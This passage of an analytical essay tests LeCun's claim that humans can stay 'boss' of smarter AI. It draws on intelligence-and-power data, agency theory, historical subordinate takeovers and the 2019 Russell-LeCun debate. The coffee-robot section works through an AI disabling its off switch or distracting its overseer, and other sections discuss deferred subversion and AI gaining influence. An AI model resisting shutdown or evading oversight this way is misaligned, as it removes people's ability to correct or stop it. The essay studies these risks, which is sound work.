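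The theory predicts more influence for very clever leaders than its title suggests. The formula gives an influence of 0.19 at the best level of intelligence, 0.02 for someone three standard deviations above the group's average, and −0.16 for someone of average ability. So a leader whom almost nobody can understand still has more influence than one whom half the group can outthink. If Simonton is right, most leaders should be moderately clever, with few who are extremely clever and even fewer below average. The Swedish executives roughly fit this pattern.

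Brown, Wai and Chabris looked for a similar ceiling in other parts of life in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (2021). They compared the ability in youth of 48,558 people in four long-running American and British studies with their later education, work, health and social life. They found no point beyond which more ability stopped helping. The few apparent thresholds accounted for less than 1% of the differences between people and did not recur across the studies.

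The two results can both be true, since a person may have a good career and good health while her staff find her hard to follow. Neither result is direct evidence of whether clever people get power. Antonakis and colleagues studied people who already had management jobs and measured what colleagues thought of them. Brown and colleagues had a much larger sample, but having a good occupation is very different from having command over others.

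American presidents are closer to what LeCun has in mind. Antonakis and colleagues mention earlier research by Simonton in which more brilliant presidents performed better in office but had won their elections by narrower margins. They also quote the psychologist Cecil Gibb's remark that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". The sample of presidents is small, and their brilliance was estimated from the historical record rather than tested. If the pattern is real, high intelligence helps with governing but slightly hinders getting elected. That would support LeCun's argument as long as elections are the only way to power.

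### Top earners

Income is a poor stand-in for power, but everybody has one and it has no upper limit, so it is useful for studying people at the top of the scale. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) calculated the average reasoning score at each level of pay among 59,000 Swedish men. Scores rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, an IQ of about 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

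Men's reasoning scores also levelled off as the prestige of their occupations rose, but less than they did as earnings rose. Linköping University (2023) reported that differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their reasoning scores. The University of Amsterdam (2023) attributed the pattern among high earners largely to luck and social background, but noted that the research covered only cognitive skills and only Swedish men.

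This looks like strong support for LeCun, because it suggests that above a fairly modest level, greater intelligence doesn't help a man rise further, but the pattern is different in Finland. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) repeated the analysis with Finnish conscripts, using earnings at the same ages, 35 to 45. The two countries' graphs are nearly identical below the top tenth of earners. Above that point, the Finnish line steepens while the Swedish one flattens. Finns in the top 1% of earners averaged the 80th percentile for reasoning, compared with the 68th for those who earned more than about 90% of men.

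In Finland, 29% of the top 1% of earners had the highest mark for reasoning. That mark was easier to get than in Sweden, because scores had risen gradually for years before the army adjusted the scale, so the 29% isn't comparable with Swedish percentages. The shape of the line is more reliable. Terviö's paper is a preliminary draft, and he calls the difference between the two countries a mystery.

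Terviö also examined how earnings varied with reasoning ability, and found that they rose at every level of ability and fastest near the top. Men in the top 1% for reasoning were far likelier than others to be among Finland's top 1% of wage earners, but they were in that group in only 11% of the years he observed. Even that figure is slightly inflated, because men aged 35 to 45 earn more than most people anyway and because Terviö weighted the parts of the test to predict earnings as well as possible.

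### A worked example

An idealised case shows how clever a ruler one should expect for a given correlation between reasoning and power.

Suppose that reasoning ability and power both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that their correlation is *r*. Someone who is *p* standard deviations above average in power will then be, on average, *r* × *p* standard deviations above average in reasoning. The most powerful of a million people will typically be about 4.86 standard deviations above average in power, so their expected IQ is 100 + 15 × 4.86 × *r*.

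| Correlation between reasoning and power | Expected IQ of the most powerful person | People in the million who score higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 122 | 72,000 |
| 0.5 | 136 | 7,500 |
| 0.8 | 158 | 50 |

Even if the correlation between intelligence and power were 0.8, which would be enormous by the standards of social science, the ruler would probably have 50 cleverer subjects. At 0.3, the cleverer subjects would fill a large stadium. Individual cases would vary a good deal around these averages. At 0.3, the most powerful person has about a 6% chance of having a below-average IQ and about an 18% chance of being in the top 1%.

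If the correlation between intelligence and power is again 0.3, someone with an IQ of 145 is about 54 times as likely as someone with an IQ of 100 to be among the ten most powerful people in a million. Yet most probably none of those ten will have an IQ as high as 145, because only about 1,350 people in the million do, and each has roughly a 1 in 5,000 chance, or a little better, of being in the top ten. People of merely good ability fill most of the places because there are so many of them, although each has much worse odds.

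If intelligence and power were uncorrelated, leaders would be of average intelligence. In the Swedish evidence, they are about one standard deviation above average, roughly what a modest but real advantage would produce at the top of a large population.

One can also work backwards from the Swedish executives' scores to estimate the correlation between reasoning and business power. If the 148 men who ran large companies, out of 1.27 million, were at the very top of a scale of business power, they would average about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean on that scale. They averaged 1.04 standard deviations above the mean in reasoning, and dividing 1.04 by 3.9 gives a correlation of about 0.27. Judge, Colbert and Ilies reached the same figure by a completely different method, but the measures are so different that the exact match is probably luck.

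The bell-curve model doesn't fit perfectly. With a correlation of 0.27, it would put about 35 of the 148 executives in the top band for reasoning and about ten in the bottom four bands, which hold a third of all men. In fact there were 25 in the top band and one in the bottom four, so the executives' scores are closer together than the model predicts. Reasoning seems to work partly as an entry requirement, which nearly all of them met, and to make less difference once a man is well past it. Adams and colleagues take reasoning, character and height together and reach a similar view, that these traits seem necessary for the top jobs but nowhere near sufficient.

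### How far the example can be trusted

Power in the real world is not normally distributed. A president may have thousands of times as much of it as a mayor, while nobody has an IQ thousands of times anyone else's. But one can still rank people by power and place the ranks on a bell curve. The example's accuracy then depends on whether the link between reasoning and rank is as strong at the top as in the middle, and Keuschnigg and Terviö disagree about this for income. If Sweden is typical, the example exaggerates how much extra reasoning helps at the top, and if Finland is typical, it may understate it.

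The army tests are also too coarse to settle the question. They give the top mark, a 9, to everyone above an IQ of about 126, so the best reasoner in a school class may score the same as the best in the country. LeCun means Einstein when he talks about the smartest people, and conscription records can't distinguish a possible Einstein from the rest of the 4% of young men who got full marks. A superhuman AI would be beyond the range of any of these tests.

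A correlation also doesn't show that reasoning itself lifts people into power. Clever men tend to have more of the other qualities that the Swedish psychologists were rating, and these could explain much of the correlation. Adams and colleagues found that men who scored one standard deviation higher in reasoning were 0.55 percentage points more likely to be a chief executive in a given year, from a base of 1.1%. When they took character and height into account, the difference shrank to 0.31 points. So nearly half of the apparent benefit of reasoning came from traits that go along with it. The factor of twelve for large companies must be partly inflated in the same way.

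The remaining advantage is still considerable. But anyone who uses the human evidence to warn people about AI faces the same difficulty as LeCun. If intelligence brings people power mainly when combined with confidence and an even temper, a machine with intelligence alone might gain less power from it.

### Whether clever people choose other work

LeCun says geniuses rarely hold high office because they don't want to. Economists have a related theory that able people stay out of politics because they can earn more elsewhere.

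Career choice clearly matters to some extent. Someone who spends their twenties training as a surgeon isn't rising through a political party during those years. Dal Bó and colleagues found abler politicians at the top of party lists in municipalities that paid their mayors well relative to local earnings. They also found that politics attracted relatively less able people from occupations where pay rises steeply with age, since a political career there means giving up more income.

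Yet the main result contradicts the economists' theory. Swedish politicians were cleverer than average, even though they had earned more than other people before taking office and so had more to lose by entering politics. Most councillors do the work in their spare time, for a small payment per meeting. Even in local parties with almost no prospect of winning a full-time post, politicians were considerably cleverer than their neighbours. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that many able people simply want to take part in politics.

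Adams and colleagues tested the same explanation in business. They counted about 54,000 men whose combination of reasoning, character and height was better than that of the median large-company head. Some were doctors, academics or engineers, and a quarter were in jobs that needed only low or medium skill. But a third, about 18,000, were in corporate management, and 3,610 of those were running smaller companies. Because these men had chosen the right kind of career and still weren't running large companies, Adams and colleagues doubt that preferences can explain much of the shortage.

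They are probably right that many of these men would have liked a bigger job. But the count is weak evidence about whether ability helps, because the sample had only 148 large-company heads. Even if boards had chosen on ability alone, nearly all of the 18,000 qualified managers would have missed out on those jobs.

The Swedish election lists are more useful because they include people who ran and lost. Unsuccessful candidates for municipal councils had an average reasoning score of 5.6, half a point above the average man, so wanting office went with slightly higher intelligence. This is some evidence against LeCun's view that the wish to lead is unrelated to intelligence, though agreeing to appear on a party list in a small town doesn't show much of a drive to dominate. The average also doesn't show whether the most intelligent people avoid running, which is what he actually claims.

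Candidates who won their seats averaged 6.0, and those who became mayor averaged 6.4. So among people who ran for office, better reasoners tended to get further. That counts against the claim that clever people seek power but mostly fail because intelligence doesn't help.

The parties mostly decided which candidates got seats. Swedish voters can mark a preferred candidate, but this has changed the result for only a handful of politicians. Otherwise, seats go to candidates in the order their party ranked them. The top candidate on a list was on average a better reasoner than those below, and the parties seemed to favour ability more strongly where elections were close. Party members had watched the candidates argue and propose policies, and chose to put the clever ones first. The successful candidates thus owed their power to colleagues who thought their intelligence would help the party.

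## Why people obey leaders less able than themselves

LeCun is right that people commonly work for leaders less intelligent than themselves. The Swedish economists who reason better than their members of parliament do not try to overthrow them, and most advisers who are cleverer than their minister go on advising. Whether superhuman AI on a leader's staff would do the same depends on why people obey less able leaders, which economists and sociologists have long studied.

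### Delegating to someone who knows more

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, defined an agency relationship as a contract under which one person, the *principal*, engages another, the *agent*, to perform a service and delegates some decisions to them. They argued that if both look after their own interests, the agent will probably not always do what is best for the principal. Their paper opens with Adam Smith's remark from 1776 that company directors, who manage other people's money, can't be expected to watch over it as anxiously as partners watch over their own.

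Delegation goes wrong when the agent wants something different from the principal and also knows things the principal doesn't. The agent may hide what he does, like an employee who slacks when nobody is looking, or what he knows, like a car dealer who doesn't mention the rust he has seen. If an expert wants exactly what his boss wants, it does no harm for him to keep secrets.

Suppose a factory owner hires an engineer to install a production line. The line has an 80% chance of running properly if she works hard and a 50% chance if she doesn't. A working line is worth $200,000 to the owner, and a broken one is worth nothing. She won't take a job with guaranteed pay below $60,000, and she would want another $12,000 to work hard. The owner can't see how hard she works.

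On a flat salary of $60,000, the employee coasts because hard work would gain her nothing. She would need to expect at least $12,000 more to work hard. The owner could promise her a bonus if the line runs. Hard work raises her chance of getting the bonus by 30 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $12,000 / 0.3 = $40,000. If she works hard, she gets the bonus 80% of the time, which costs the owner $32,000 on average. Or he could pay an inspector $15,000 to report any coasting, and pay her $72,000 only if the report is good.

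| Arrangement | What the engineer does | Owner's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Flat salary | Coasts | $40,000 |
| Salary and bonus | Works hard | $68,000 |
| Inspector | Works hard | $73,000 |
| Owner sees her effort for free | Works hard | $88,000 |

The bonus leaves the engineer $20,000 better off than she needed to be to take the job and work hard. Economists call this surplus an *agency rent*. Using the inspector is cheaper, but only because the owner can dismiss the engineer or withhold her pay after a bad report.

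Jensen and Meckling divided the cost of delegation into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guaranteeing good behaviour (the engineer might pay for a warranty on her own work), and the *residual loss* that remains after both. The owner is $15,000 short of the ideal with the inspector, all of it spent on monitoring. He is $48,000 short with the flat salary, all of it residual loss.

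Suppose the engineer is brilliant instead. The line runs 95% of the time if she works hard and 75% of the time if she coasts, but her methods are too advanced for the inspector to judge. To get her to work hard, the owner would have to raise the bonus to $60,000, because her effort now makes less difference, and he would make only $73,000. He makes more, $90,000, by paying the flat salary and letting her coast. If he could observe her effort for free, he would make $118,000, so delegation now costs him $28,000 instead of $15,000. He still makes $17,000 more than he did with the ordinary engineer.

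Given these numbers, it makes good sense for LeCun to enjoy having cleverer staff. But the example lets the engineer choose only between working and coasting. She can't sell the designs to a competitor or lock the owner out of his factory.

### The dilettante and the expert

The German sociologist Max Weber described a similar imbalance in government half a century before Jensen and Meckling. In the chapter on bureaucracy in *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, he wrote that a political master is always a "dilettante facing the expert" when dealing with trained officials. He thought this was true of kings, parliaments, elected presidents and voters in a referendum. Officials widen the gap by keeping their knowledge secret, and they prefer a parliament that knows little. When Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, his officials treated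 them as an amateur's passing notions and ignored them.

Frederick kept his throne, but the serfs were not freed. Over serfdom, he had what the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole later called *formal authority*, the right to decide, without *real authority*, control over what actually happens. As *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) summarises their work, real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative. LeCun's promise that "we will still be their boss" could therefore hold formally while the staff made most of the substantive decisions.

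That isn't always bad for the boss. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point to another of Aghion and Tirole's results. An agent who expects the boss to overrule him has less reason to find things out, so a boss may gain by knowing too little to interfere. LeCun runs a laboratory in a similar way. But *Behavioural feasible set* also cites a result by the economist Wouter Dessein, that handing decisions to a better-informed agent benefits the boss only if the agent wants nearly the same things.

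### What keeps able staff in place

Much of what restrains an able subordinate comes from people other than the boss, so the gap in ability between subordinate and boss often matters less than the gap between the subordinate and everyone else.

The law can make people obey leaders less able than themselves. A finance director may understand the accounts far better than the chief executive, but if he steals he will face auditors, detectives and a prosecutor with accountants of her own. This can deter him even if his boss could never catch him, as long as the best of those investigators could.

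Rivals can restrain an expert even when the ruler is dull. Weber thought kings had a strong hold over their officials because ambitious juniors were always waiting to replace anyone inconvenient. Kings also set up councils where experts argued in front of them and kept each other in check. A ruler who can't judge any single adviser may still learn a lot from hearing them disagree. Fama and Jensen (1983) argued that companies and many other organisations similarly separate the people who propose and carry out decisions from those who approve and monitor them. These checks work only if the experts are roughly equal and don't collude to fool the person at the top.

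Even the cleverest minister needs clerks, drivers and soldiers. Weber described the individual official as a small cog in a machine that only the people at the top can start or stop. An official who wants to defy them has to persuade colleagues who have their own jobs to protect. This restraint works because even the most intelligent person can't replace all those colleagues, though an AI running in many copies might.

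Pay can lead people to obey a leader much less able than themselves. A factory owner can pay an engineer to build a production line he doesn't understand, as long as he can tell whether it runs. Pay stops working if the engineer is clever enough to make a bad line look good, or if she can take more money than he would offer her.

The authority of an office hardly depends on the holder's ability. People obey a minister largely because they expect everyone else to, and they will obey the next one for the same reason. Weber noted that an occupying army can keep a country's civil service running by changing only the top officials. He also described how Bismarck, the German chancellor, spent years making his ministers dependent on him, then found when he resigned that they carried on undisturbed.

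When LeCun says that most staff don't want their leader's place, he is relying on loyalty and lack of ambition to restrain them. Neither restraint requires the two sides to be equal. A devoted nurse is no danger to a patient with dementia, however much better she reasons than he does. But Weber added that a modern official is loyal to the purpose of the office, and so that loyalty may not extend to the person giving the orders.

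It is hard to know how content human staff would remain without the other restraints. A deputy with one chance in a hundred of becoming director may sensibly and sincerely stop wanting the job. Weber thought that officials without property were easier to rule, because only those with money of their own could risk dismissal. If he was right, some of the obedience that looks like a mild temperament comes from needing a salary.

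A superhuman AI would by definition outdo the auditors, the detectives and its human rivals, so those restraints would weaken unless other AI systems did the checking. Loyalty and lack of ambition could still restrain an AI however much more intelligent than people it was, if engineers knew how to produce them. Many clever people work quietly in offices for less clever ones, but this is weaker evidence for LeCun than it seems, because nearly all of them are subject to every restraint at once.

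### Subordinates who took over

Some staffs did replace their masters. The mayors of the palace began as household managers for the Merovingian kings, who ruled the Franks in what is now France and western Germany. From the mid-seventh century the kings became ceremonial and the mayors governed. One mayor, Charles Martel, ruled for his last four years with no king on the throne. His sons Pepin and Carloman made Childeric III king in 743. In 751, after Carloman had retired to a monastery, Pepin removed Childeric and became king himself.

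According to annals written later under Pepin's own dynasty, before taking the throne he asked Pope Zachary whether it was right for a man without power to be called king, and the pope answered that the man who had the power should be king. Childeric lost his long hair, a mark of Merovingian royalty, and went to a monastery. About a century earlier, the mayor Grimoald had tried to put his own son on the throne, and the attempt ended in his death. Both mayors already had the real authority, but Pepin also had enough support from nobles and the Church to take the formal authority.

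Nobody knows whether Pepin was cleverer than Childeric, and the surviving accounts come mostly from the winning side. But his family had dominated the office for three generations, and land, armed followers and control of royal appointments pass from father to son more reliably than exceptional talent does.

Weber pointed out that slaves were indispensable to many economies but gained no power from it. The Mamluks of Egypt, who were slave soldiers, did take power. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought boys, most of them Turks from the steppe, and had them trained as cavalry. He died in November 1249, during a French crusade against Egypt, and his Mamluks did much to defeat the invaders. His heir Turanshah then began promoting his own followers over them. In May 1250 Mamluk officers killed him, and Mamluk sultans ruled Egypt until 1517. Nothing suggests that the Mamluks reasoned better than the court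 they overthrew, but they had weapons, training and comradeship, and Turanshah's threat to their careers gave them a motive.

Stalin became general secretary of the Russian Communist Party in April 1922, when the post looked like office work. It gave him great influence over appointments throughout the party, and so over the delegates who voted at its congresses. That winter Lenin, already ill, dictated notes warning that Stalin had gathered enormous power and proposing to move him to another job. In the same notes he called Leon Trotsky perhaps the most capable man in the leadership. The other leaders kept Stalin on. By the end of 1929 he had beaten them all, Trotsky was in exile, and the committee that had appointed Stalin consisted largely of people he had chosen.

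Position seems to have mattered more than reasoning ability in all three takeovers. Skill at using the position mattered too, since several men had run the party's secretariat before Stalin without becoming dictator. This fits LeCun's view that the most intelligent people don't automatically gain power. But the takeovers also give reason to worry about delegation, because rulers had handed their subordinates control of armies, appointments and the daily running of the state, much as LeCun expects people to hand work to machines.

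Three cases in twelve centuries are almost no evidence of how often staff take over, and far more staffs never try. Most of those staffs, though, never had the means. Subordinates who did, such as generals and palace guards in countries where no court could punish a successful rebel, are more informative, and they have removed a great many rulers. The finance directors of listed companies, who work under auditors, police and shareholders, very rarely seize anything. The rarity of mutiny in ordinary offices is good evidence that these restraints together work on human beings, but it doesn't show which of them could safely be removed.

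### Whether the theory carries over to AI

In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a gradual catastrophe in which AI systems become very good at goals that are easy to measure, such as reported profit, while people lose control over the things they care about. In this scenario, systems that seek influence become entrenched and may eventually stop obeying people. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that this amounted to predicting an enormous agency failure, and that he knew of nothing in the large literature on agency to support the prediction.

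Hanson expected the losses from delegation to grow roughly in step with the value of the work. If a brilliant engineer produces twice as much as another, her employer loses about twice as much to slack but is still better off. Hanson's list of things that economists have found to make delegation harder included hidden information, noisy results, agents who are hard to replace and agents who can coordinate with one another, but not greater intelligence. He added that most models of delegation assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses in them are still usually modest.

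He was comparing agents who differ only in intelligence, and much of the argument depends on that condition. A much cleverer agent will usually know more that the principal doesn't, may be harder to replace, and may find it easier to coordinate with others. All of these are on Hanson's list. A reader in the later discussion also pointed out that nobody can use a model of perfectly rational agents to find out what happens when agents get smarter.

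Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen looking for people to manage the kingdom. He suspected that the child would do better with abler agents. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019) with examples of child kings who had fared badly. Richard III, the official protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. The ten-year-old king Athitayawong of Ayutthaya, in present-day Thailand, lasted 36 days before his chief administrator removed him. Armstrong concluded that economists mostly study places where institutions punish gross betrayal, and that Hanson was therefore assuming institutions or rivals could still punish a powerful AI.

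One commenter objected that Armstrong had chosen his examples selectively, and proposed a fairer test, which was to compare how often advisers deposed child rulers and adult ones. If children were deposed no more often, a wide gap in judgement between ruler and adviser would seem to pose little danger to the ruler. Nobody in the exchange supplied the figures. Even a higher rate for children would be hard to interpret, because a child king also has fewer allies of his own.

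Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the economic literature in 2020 and consulted several specialists in contract theory. They found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. They also found that small changes to the models' assumptions could change the results a great deal, so conclusions about insurance or executive pay might not apply to anything else. Most models assumed that courts would enforce the contract. Carlier and Davidson thought this reasonable for AI about as intelligent as people, or where other powerful AI systems did the enforcing, but not for a machine that the police could not restrain.

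Their most damaging point was that economists almost always assume the principal has a complete list of the things the agent could do, whereas the fear about superhuman AI is often that it will do something its owners hadn't thought of. A model of the factory that gives the engineer only two choices will never predict that she locks the owner out, however clever she is, because the modeller left that choice out. Adding it would make the disaster possible in the model, but only because the modeller had put it there. Carlier and Davidson therefore doubted that better models of this kind would settle much.

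They also asked Christiano whether he expected unusually large agency rents. He didn't, but he thought AI systems might earn ordinary rents, save them and later use them to gain influence over the future. Agency theory explains little about that, since it measures how much an agent gets from a job, not how he later uses it. If a bodyguard buys a gun with his wages and shoots his employer, the theory covers only the wages. Hanson's essay accepts a related worry, that AI systems which earned and saved might eventually own most of the world's capital.

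Hanson replied that he had never called the literature strong evidence against disaster, and had said only that people who think AI is radically different from other agents should have to argue for it. He wrote that anyone can dismiss any theory by complaining about its assumptions, and that real employers are already unaware of many things their employees could do. This is a fair defence of economics, but a theory that leaves out the dangerous action can't offer reassurance about it. Carlier and Davidson make the stronger argument on that question, though their result doesn't support predictions of disaster either.

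Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that AI researchers have been giving new names to old problems. For example, they consider deferred subversion, where an agent behaves well until people trust it with more, a standard case of hidden information. They also observe that checking an agent's work becomes pointless once it takes longer than doing the work oneself.

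There is less agreement about whether the old remedies still apply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) holds that incentive pay doesn't work on an artificial agent, which leaves human review and built-in limits on what the agent can do. If so, principals lose the remedy that holds up best when an agent is more able than they are, since they can offer a bonus without understanding the work. Carlier and Davidson had thought that principals could replace wages with something else an AI valued, such as computing power.

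Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, gives a reason to doubt that losses stay in proportion. In this model from the Bank for International Settlements, AI agents divert some of their firm's computing capacity to a task that earns them a good score but earns the owner nothing. When many agents do this, wages fall, which makes honest work more profitable and draws some capacity back. But the risk of a loss that hits all firms also rises, and because such a loss doesn't affect the agents' scores, honest work becomes less attractive to them. As a result, the same economy can settle at either low or high diversion. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values for the model's parameters and got a single outcome with fairly little diversion, although the opinions of AI models are weak evidence for an estimate.

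Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, come closest to the question Hanson and his critics were debating. Their principal knows neither what the agent wants nor what it can do. Agents can hide ability but can't fake it. If abler agents are also better disposed, the principal can give more freedom to those that prove their ability, and she does as well as if she had known their aims and abilities from the start. If abler agents are worse disposed, they will hide their ability to avoid restrictions, and she can do no better than give every agent the same limited permissions. The model assumes that agents can't exceed their permissions. It doesn't establish whether AI systems will be better or worse disposed as they become more capable.

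## Whether AI staff would take direction

LeCun's motive claim implies that because AI systems did not evolve, they will not want to rule anyone unless people make them want to. His design claim is that engineers will build them to defer to people. In 2019 he defended both claims against Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Russell thought the example of a robot fetching coffee was enough to refute the motive claim.

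### The 2019 exchange

The argument took place on Facebook, under LeCun's link to his Scientific American article with Zador, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the text. Elliot Olds, a commenter, wrote that people who fear AI expect it to seek power and survival as *instrumental goals*, which it pursues only because they help it reach another goal. In his example, an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down, because that would end its earnings, and would try to become more powerful so that it could earn more.

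Russell reduced this to a toy model in which an agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the agent off on the way, but the agent can press a button to switch off the human first. The best plan includes pressing the button, even if the human is very unlikely to interfere. Russell pointed out that this requires no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct, and called it "a simple mathematical observation".

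When Yoshua Bengio asked for his response, LeCun said that the robot would stop caring about its survival once it had delivered the coffee. He said nobody competent would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, or without a way to add more later. He also argued that any machine could be physically attacked, and that a second machine built only to stop the first would win if it had similar computing power. He thought Russell's problem belonged to a fantasy world where people clever enough to build superintelligent machines gave them "moronic objectives with no safeguards".

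Zador doubted that attacking the human was the best plan, since people would retaliate and put the coffee at greater risk. An all-powerful robot, he said, would have gentler options, such as a forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that the attack was optimal in the model as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody can switch off was one of the things he wanted to avoid. Russell's argument was stronger, because people would still lose control of a robot that used Zador's forcefield instead of violence.

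LeCun compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes, and asked why anyone would be stupid enough to leave them out. He also argued that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones, since otherwise orangutans would dominate each other. Russell answered that people build machines with the wrong objectives all the time, citing social media systems that maximise clicks.

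LeCun said that Facebook, his employer, had dropped that objective several years earlier. Russell took the episode as proof that a company could put the wrong objective into an extremely powerful system, which LeCun had said only stupid people would do. LeCun thought it proved that people correct the bad effects of a technology once they notice them, as Facebook had. But Facebook's software could not resist correction, and Russell was worried about machines that would resist it.

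Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing any mismatch between a machine's objectives and human values, while Russell was not. Bengio also worried that an AI might foil attempts to set its objectives if it were intelligent enough. LeCun replied that people could build equally powerful AI to set them, much as some image generators learn from a second network that judges their output. Bengio answered that such judges tend to be biased, and that training a system against a fixed judge does not work well.

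By the end, LeCun thought they agreed that nobody can foresee every effect of an objective, so people must be able to change objectives when problems appear. He disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could change. Bengio replied that more powerful agents can more easily exploit a flawed objective and do more damage, which leaves people less time to react.

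### The coffee robot in numbers

Russell gave no numbers, but invented ones can illustrate his argument. Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, nothing else matters to it, and there is a 2% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves its off switch alone, the expected value is 0.98. Disabling the switch makes delivery certain but takes some effort, which subtracts 0.01, so the robot disables the switch for an expected value of 0.99.

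LeCun's safeguard would be an extra term in the objective, such as a penalty of 0.05 for disabling the switch. This lowers the value of the plan to disable it to 0.94, so the robot leaves the switch alone. Any penalty above 0.01 would have been enough. This supports LeCun's remark that instrumental goals are weak, since avoiding shutdown is worth only 0.02 to this robot and a small penalty is enough to deter it.

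But the robot might also be able to distract the person with the switch, perhaps by sending a message that calls her to another room. Suppose this takes an effort of 0.005 and the designers never thought to penalise it.

| What the robot does | Value without a safeguard | Value with LeCun's safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Disables the switch | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Distracts the person | 0.995 | 0.995 |

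The robot's best plan is now to distract her, which the safeguard does not discourage. The designers can penalise that too, but the robot will obey only once they have dealt with every trick that would make it lose less than 0.02. A more intelligent robot will usually know more such tricks, so greater intelligence can make it less obedient without changing its goals.

The penalty also has to match the value of the task. If the task is worth *V* instead of 1, the robot gains 0.02 × *V* by disabling the switch and loses 0.06 in effort and penalty, so it disables the switch again once *V* is above 3.

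Russell's remedy was to make machines uncertain about what people want. Suppose the person reaches for the switch only when the robot is about to do something harmful, such as scalding a child, and the robot counts that harm as −1. Disabling the switch is then worth 0.98 − 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.95, and distracting the person is worth 0.955. Leaving the switch alone is still worth 0.98, so the robot no longer gains from the distraction and obeys without any penalty.

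This works only if the robot cares about the harm and trusts her judgement. If it came to believe that more than five in eight of her interventions were mistakes, it would go back to distracting her. This is a problem for LeCun's comparison to a boss with cleverer staff, because a superhuman AI might often think its boss was mistaken, and might often be right.

The coffee robot example shows that a machine could resist control without a drive to dominate, but it doesn't show that the systems people train behave this way. Russell's agent compares every available plan and picks the one with the highest value. A system trained on many examples of fetching coffee might simply fetch it, without considering its off switch. LeCun made this objection in 2019, when he said that essentially no AI system was autonomous. He argued that engineers trained each system in advance and that it then carried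 out its task without referring to the objective, so it couldn't depart from what it had learned.

*Fetch The Coffee!* (2019) develops a different defence of LeCun, similar to Pinker's reply about machines that follow a goal too literally. A robot that can follow an instruction nobody prepared it for must work out much that the instruction leaves unsaid, such as that the coffee should be hot, that a picture of coffee won't do and that it shouldn't travel via Timbuktu. It would be odd if a robot that understood all this concluded that killing someone on the way was fine. A generally intelligent machine might therefore have some safeguards that nobody had to add separately.

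Commenters replied that such a robot's real objective would be something like satisfying requests, and that it might handle this request sensibly but pursue the wider objective dangerously. That is possible, though the robot would at least be less likely to make the crude mistakes in older stories about AI.

### Objectives and guardrails

LeCun's plan for making AI obedient would create a machine that resembles Russell's agent more than the AI of 2019 did. He set out the plan in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and has promoted it in talks since.

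Today's chatbots run on language models, which produce text one piece at a time. LeCun told Griffiths in 2023 that these models are "intrinsically unsafe", and predicted that more controllable systems would replace them within five years. His alternative would search for a plan before acting. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard, shows how. The system forms an estimate of the present state of the world, *s*₀. It then imagines a sequence of actions, and a *world model*, a component that predicts the effects of actions, works out the states *s*₁ to *s*ₙ that would follow. The system looks for the sequence that minimises

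T(*s*ₙ) + G(*s*₁) + G(*s*₂) + … + G(*s*ₙ)

Here T measures how far the final state is from the goal, and G is a *guardrail*, a penalty that rises when a state is unsafe. LeCun's example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. The system first plans to reach the airport, then plans to get a taxi, then plans to go down to the street. Guardrails apply at each level of planning.

These guardrails would be stronger than the penalty in the coffee example because they apply to predicted states instead of a list of forbidden acts. A guardrail could heavily penalize any state in which people cannot stop the robot. It would rule out distracting the person as well as disabling the switch, even if no designer had thought of distraction. LeCun claims such guardrails can make AI "safe by construction".

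But somebody has to write G, and the machine has to compute it from data from its cameras and other sensors. The rule that people must remain able to stop the robot is easy to state in English, but much harder to specify for cases where the person with the switch is asleep, misinformed or too busy to look.

LeCun's statements about changing objectives are also hard to reconcile. In 2019 he said people must be able to change a machine's objectives quickly when problems emerge. But in the 2022 design, the *intrinsic cost*, which sets the agent's basic drives, is hard-wired. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a second part, the critic, which can learn, but it learns to predict future values of the fixed cost.

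Keeping the intrinsic cost fixed makes sense because an agent that could rewrite its own drives might remove the ones that restrain it. But the 2022 paper also rules out changes from outside. If engineers do keep a way to replace a bad cost, the agent may have a reason to stop them. The coffee robot might not fetch the coffee if it were given a new objective, so it may have the same reason to prevent that change as it has to protect its power supply.

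Steven Byrnes, who researches how to give brain-like AI safe motives, examined the design in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He accepts that it might lead to AI that is controllable and kind, but objects that nobody knows what to put in the intrinsic cost to get that result. The 2022 paper offers only brief suggestions, such as making the agent feel discomfort at human pain and pleasure at human company and praise.

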